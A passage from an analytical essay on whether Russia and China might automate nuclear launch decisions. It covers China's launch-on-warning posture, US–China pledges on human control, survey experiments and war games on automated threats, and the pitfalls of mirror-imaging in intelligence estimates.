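The wording also doesn't specify when the human has to decide. Suppose a Chinese leader switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis and was killed an hour later. Any launch after that would be automatic, yet his government could say that a human had made the decision by activating the system. The Soviet designers whose trigger Marshal Akhromeev rejected could have said the same. Nothing suggests that Xi's negotiators had this loophole in mind, but a promise meant to exclude a dead hand would have to close it.

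The US Department of Defense, which is not sympathetic to Beijing, says China has been unwilling to advance talks on nuclear risk reduction except in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation counts against Gordon Chang's reading of Chinese silence as a wish to automate, since this is the one subject on which China has not been silent. Singer thinks the agreement came easily because neither leader would have considered handing that decision to a machine. If he is right, the statement is decent evidence of what Xi wants but does little to restrain him.

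A broader but vaguer understanding followed two years later. On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control, since a person who only confirms a machine's recommendation is still involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

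### The move toward launch on warning

Defenders of the US claims can make a strong case that China's nuclear forces are moving away from the textbook description. In 2020, the US Department of Defense put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double over the decade. The department put it in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The 2020 forecast was much too low, rather than a worst-case estimate.

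The growth matters less for automation than what China is doing with it. The department says China probably made progress in 2024 toward what it calls an early-warning counterstrike, "similar to launch on warning". Its evidence comes in several pieces:

- China probably added two early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Such satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.
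- Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert when the missiles are still thousands of kilometres away.
- The PLA has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class. Such missiles can launch quickly.
- In December 2024, it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike of this kind would require.

A missile canister marked DF-31BJ, which China displayed at a parade in September 2025, supports the silo evidence. The Federation of American Scientists reads the J as standing for *jing*, or "well", the word the PLA uses for a silo.

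In 2019, Cunningham judged that China was probably a decade away from being able to launch on warning, because it lacked the satellites. China got them sooner than she expected, which makes the argument from delayed retaliation much weaker. An alert four minutes into an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight would leave Beijing about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, reach a decision, send the order and launch. That is very little time if two committees have to agree.

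China may not be able to use those minutes yet. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads. Their detailed table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 620 and notes that most are probably in storage. They estimate that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but call this figure very uncertain. It allows for submarines that may now be carrying nuclear missiles on patrol. Even if all 34 were in silos, about two-thirds of the silos that the Pentagon counts as loaded would hold missiles that have no warheads and so cannot be used in a nuclear counterstrike.

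So either the estimate of 34 is too low, or China could launch most of its silo missiles on warning only after a crisis had led it to bring out the warheads. In the second case, the leadership would have to make a deliberate decision, probably hours or days before it faced any short deadline. That is much safer than a force that is always ready to launch, though leaders are also most likely to believe a false alarm during such a crisis.

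Launch on warning does not imply launch automation. The United States has kept the option for decades, with the president making the decision. The Soviet Union also drilled for it, apparently without adopting an automatic trigger. The Pentagon describes a Chinese system in which warning data enables "a command authority" to launch, which means that people make the decision. Launch on warning does make those people depend on automated sensors, because they must decide before any warhead lands. The Pentagon describes the satellites and radars but not who, if anyone, checks an alert before it reaches the leaders. Stanislav Petrov had that job in the Soviet Union in 1983. Whether anyone has it in China is a more pressing question than whether China wants an automatic launch system.

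### How binding is no first use?

Launch on warning also makes the pledge harder to keep. Cunningham reports that some Chinese strategists dispute whether it is compatible with no first use. A state that launches after detecting incoming missiles can say that the enemy attacked first, but if the alarm is false, China will have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its pledge. A false alarm could do much less harm under the older posture, because China would wait for explosions before retaliating.

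The US Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter other countries from joining a conventional war, most obviously over Taiwan. That aim is hard to reconcile with a pledge to use them only in response to a nuclear attack. The department also believes China is probably pursuing warheads below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes on military targets, though it describes these strikes as counterstrikes too. Outsiders cannot verify the pledge, and a Chinese leader could abandon it quickly.

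Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese sources to argue that the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' view of who the main adversary is since the 1960s. On that account, a bigger arsenal reflects a more dangerous opponent, the United States, and does not necessarily mean that China has given up its old strategy. Tong Zhao traces the buildup to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, a political motive that has little to do with reaction times.

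China's no-first-use pledge matters less to the question of automation than both sides tend to assume, though doubts about the pledge are reasonable. If China broke it and struck first, China would choose when to attack, so its leaders would not need a machine to make the decision quickly.

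## Whether authoritarian leaders are more likely to automate, and who is mirror-imaging

There is no good public evidence that Russia or China lets a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the claim that they are more willing to do so rests largely on their type of government. Robert Work made an early version of this argument when he predicted that authoritarian regimes would gravitate towards full automation. But writers who agree that authoritarian rulers hoard power and trust few people draw opposite conclusions about whether such rulers would automate nuclear launch.

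### Opposite predictions from one premise

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues in a Modern War Institute article that a regime afraid of a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted officials are involved. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. Johnson thinks AI might appeal to Beijing as a way to keep tight central control. He expects democracies to be more reluctant because they have accountable leaders, established launch procedures and mature relations between civilians and the military.

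In a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of his life to a machine, and that autocrats would be the least willing. He also thinks an elected leader who proposed it would wreck his own career. That restraint doesn't apply to autocrats, so his argument about them depends entirely on what they want.

Neither writer has a case of an autocrat facing this choice and deciding it the way he predicts. Johnson's Soviet example is VRYAN, a computer program meant to alert Soviet leaders to a surprise American attack. Its input data were often biased, and its output made the Kremlin more afraid. That is a good reason to worry about automated warning, but VRYAN could not launch anything. Johnson's evidence of Chinese willingness is facial recognition and social-credit scoring, which are tools for controlling citizens. Singer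 cites the Chinese chairman's sole authority over nuclear weapons, but we can't infer from it what the chairman would want to happen after his death.

Which of them is right depends on what the ruler fears most. If he mainly fears disloyal officers, he doesn't need a machine, because he can keep the weapons out of their hands, as China does by storing warheads apart from missiles. If he mainly fears decapitation, he needs someone or something to act after he is dead. He can give his generals authority in advance, as American presidents did, but if he doesn't trust them, he may prefer a machine. So Johnson's argument works best for a ruler who has both fears.

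Singer is surely right that a ruler who mainly fears losing personal control will reject any machine that could start a war while he is alive. But he gives up much less with a system that he switches on only in a crisis and that acts only once he is dead. He mainly loses the certainty that it won't malfunction.

An autocrat with all these fears should therefore want a dead hand that stays off in peacetime. Perimeter comes close to that, although it leaves the last step to officers. China's leaders had reason for the same fears but, as far as outsiders know, built nothing of the kind. The argument from type of government is therefore weak even in the cases that should support it best.

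The claim that authoritarian leaders are more likely to automate works better as a prediction about how launch orders are sent. A ruler who distrusts the people between himself and the missiles gains from a link that bypasses them, and he gives up no control by installing it because he still decides whether to launch. Russia and China both have such links. The small circle of trusted officials that Johnson describes would want them, and so would Singer's autocrat, who wants machines that follow his orders.

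### Fear for the arsenal

A country's vulnerability may matter more than who rules it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that the states most likely to tolerate the risks of automation are those that doubt their forces could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also mention regimes that fear a coup, in terms much like Johnson's, but only in a sentence or two.

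China doesn't fit this view well, since its leaders apparently didn't automate launch even when their arsenal was small and easy to destroy. A larger force, with missiles in silos and on submarines, should make automation less tempting. Democracies can be tempted too, as Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand shows.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article. They now think that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. When asked whether other nuclear powers were showing more or less restraint than the United States, they pointed first to China's November 2024 statement on human control. They had argued for such a step in 2024 and count it as modest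 progress. The statement is weak evidence of restraint, but it is a step in the opposite direction from what Johnson's argument would lead us to expect.

### Would an automated threat work?

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons, or say it had, to frighten an opponent into backing down rather than to survive an attack. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash. A threat of nuclear war to protect a conquest is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer would carry it out regardless, unless someone had programmed it to take retaliation into account.

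In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea by asking people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

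They ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read the automated one put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 points higher. They were also more inclined to back down: 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, against 10.9 percent of the others.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 people took part in a second round with milder wording, which no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable. Its effect on willingness to back down pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.
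- In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. But they did not, on average, find it more believable, and put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent either way.

In their War on the Rocks essay, Schwartz and Horowitz report an effect on the public's belief of more than 13 points and call the effects "meaningful but modest". The figure probably comes from the second round, since the essay mentions over 1,000 citizens.

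The MPs' answers are odd because they backed down even though automation didn't make Russian nuclear use seem more likely to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so took the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

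All of this evidence concerns the people under threat. It shows that Moscow might gain something from automating, but it doesn't measure whether Russian leaders want that gain or would accept the danger involved. The respondents also knew that the system existed and was switched on, which no real government would know for certain. Russia would have to convince its opponents of both, and it would be very unlikely to share the source code as proof.

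Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could bluff about automating its nuclear weapons, and that such claims may be more believable from autocracies "known not to trust their military". If so, American officials who say that Russia automates its nuclear weapons could make it easier for Russia to bluff. That is a practical reason to be careful with the claim, whether or not it is true.

### Americans who wanted a dead hand

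The wish to automate is not limited to autocracies. In a series of war games reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), many teams made up largely of Americans chose to automate nuclear launch or to hand authority to lower commanders. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. A neighbouring, equally strong nuclear power stirred up an uprising in a border region and then invaded. About half the teams learned that the neighbour had a cyberweapon that could probably cut them off from their nuclear forces.

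Some of those teams wanted to make sure retaliation would happen anyway. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have announced that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. It is unclear whether that team meant machines or crews acting alone. Players also hoped such announcements would discourage the neighbour from using its cyberweapon, which is close to the reasoning Schwartz and Horowitz tested.

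Andersen brought the games to a wide audience in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 article for The Atlantic. Jacquelyn Schneider told him that players had wanted to automate launch completely in many of the games. Andersen described the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, and set the scene in the White House basement. Schneider and colleagues describe a much more mixed group of 580 players, of whom 71 percent were American, a little over half were senior professionals, and 18 percent were students or early in their careers. About one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

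So these games are weaker evidence about what heads of government would do than the article suggests. Schneider and colleagues also don't say how many teams chose automation, since they report it together with predelegation. The players had about three hours, didn't have to explain how the machine would work, and didn't bear the risk that it might malfunction. They also faced an unusually powerful cyberweapon, because the designers deliberately simulated a worst case.

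Still, the games count against the view that scruples keep the United States from automating launch. Players from a mostly American group turned to automation within an afternoon once they feared for their ability to retaliate, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green would have predicted. The games can't show whether Russian or Chinese officials would have done so more often.

### The reverse charge

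Critics of the automation claims often argue that Russian and Chinese leaders fear an accidental war just as Americans do. Defenders can reply that this is itself mirror-imaging, because the critics find launch automation reckless and expect those leaders to find it reckless too.

The reply is fairly strong. American and Soviet leaders did respond differently to the threat of decapitation. American aversion to automation also has support that may be missing elsewhere. Singer notes that Congress has called in law for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and a Russian president faces no comparable legislature. Even leaders who fear accidents equally may choose differently. A ruler who sees a one-in-ten chance of a decapitating strike may accept a risk of malfunction that would be unacceptable to a president who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance.

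American analysts have made this kind of mistake before. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when it actually had 1,371. Analysts then assumed that Moscow wanted a satisfactory deterrent and would stop building once it had one. In 1962, the intelligence agencies had unanimously judged that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba.

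The fullest statement of the reverse charge came from Team B, the CIA's outside panel, in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The report called mirror-imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. Team B argued that CIA analysts thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. The panel believed those leaders thought they could fight and win such a war. According to the report's introduction, the panel's members were chosen for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

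Team B then overestimated several Soviet programmes. According to Garthoff, it expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It exaggerated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It described a relentless military buildup just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of their spending. Garthoff had been a CIA estimator and had little sympathy for the panel, but that doesn't change numerical errors like these. He concedes that the evidence still doesn't fully settle what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war.

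The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and warns that some of the same analytical faults persist. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the procedures used in the episode and declined to judge whose estimates were correct.

Team B may well have been right that the CIA was mirror-imaging, but that did not make its own estimates right. An accusation of mirror-imaging is about how someone reached a conclusion, and a badly reasoned conclusion can still be true. In the 1960s, for example, analysts would have made better estimates of Soviet missile numbers if they had mirror-imaged more. Garthoff points out that the United States also wanted a deterrent and had already opted for more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, which should have suggested that Moscow would want about as many.

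Both sides of the argument about automation need evidence about Russia. Someone who predicts a Russian dead hand based on American fears about reaction time is mirror-imaging, and so is someone who rules it out because Americans would hate the idea.

### A probability is not a planning assumption

This example uses invented numbers to consider how much a missing pledge of human control should count as evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that a state intends to automate nuclear launch. A state with that intention would withhold the pledge 90 percent of the time, while a state without it would still do so 60 percent of the time, since governments have many other reasons to avoid promises.

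Now imagine 100 such states. Ten intend to automate, and nine of those withhold the pledge. Of the other 90, 54 withhold it too. That makes 63 states without a pledge, of which nine, or about 14 percent, intend to automate. In symbols:

P(automate | no pledge) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

The missing pledge raises the estimate only slightly, from 10 percent to 14 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that states with no plan to automate withhold pledges 60 percent of the time. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, the same silence would raise the estimate to 50 percent. The debate over Russia's missing pledge should therefore focus on how often a government with nothing to hide would refuse to give one. Moscow benefits from keeping its opponents guessing, so it would probably refuse quite often even if it had nothing to hide.

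With the original numbers, the estimate for a state that does make the pledge falls to just under 3 percent. That figure would overstate the effect of China's 2024 statement if a state that planned to automate would willingly make a pledge so hard to verify.

Team B made a cruder mistake by treating missing evidence as a sign of a threat. Garthoff writes that the panel had no intelligence of Soviet work on detecting submarines by means other than sound, and found this ominous. But if a lack of evidence raises the estimate of the threat, finding evidence of such work ought to lower it, which is absurd.

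An official who accepts the 14 percent figure can't honestly say that the state is automating, since it probably isn't, but may still want precautions because the harm would be enormous. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that NATO use war games to work out how it would respond to an automated threat, which makes sense even if the threat is unlikely. Eric Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense, illustrates this kind of planning in a 2026 report on decapitation, where he notes that capabilities do not prove intent. His subject is not automation, but the same distinction allows a planner to prepare for what Russia could build without claiming to know that Russia intends to build it.

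Precautions also have drawbacks. Garthoff writes that Cold War analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. In December 1957 they projected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the true number was four. He objects that they rarely considered how American reactions to such estimates might shape what Moscow built next.

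That objection matters for automation because some precautions could prompt the automation they are meant to guard against. A NATO war game would do little harm if Russia has no plan to automate, but new weapons aimed at Russia's leaders would increase the fear of decapitation that led to Perimeter.
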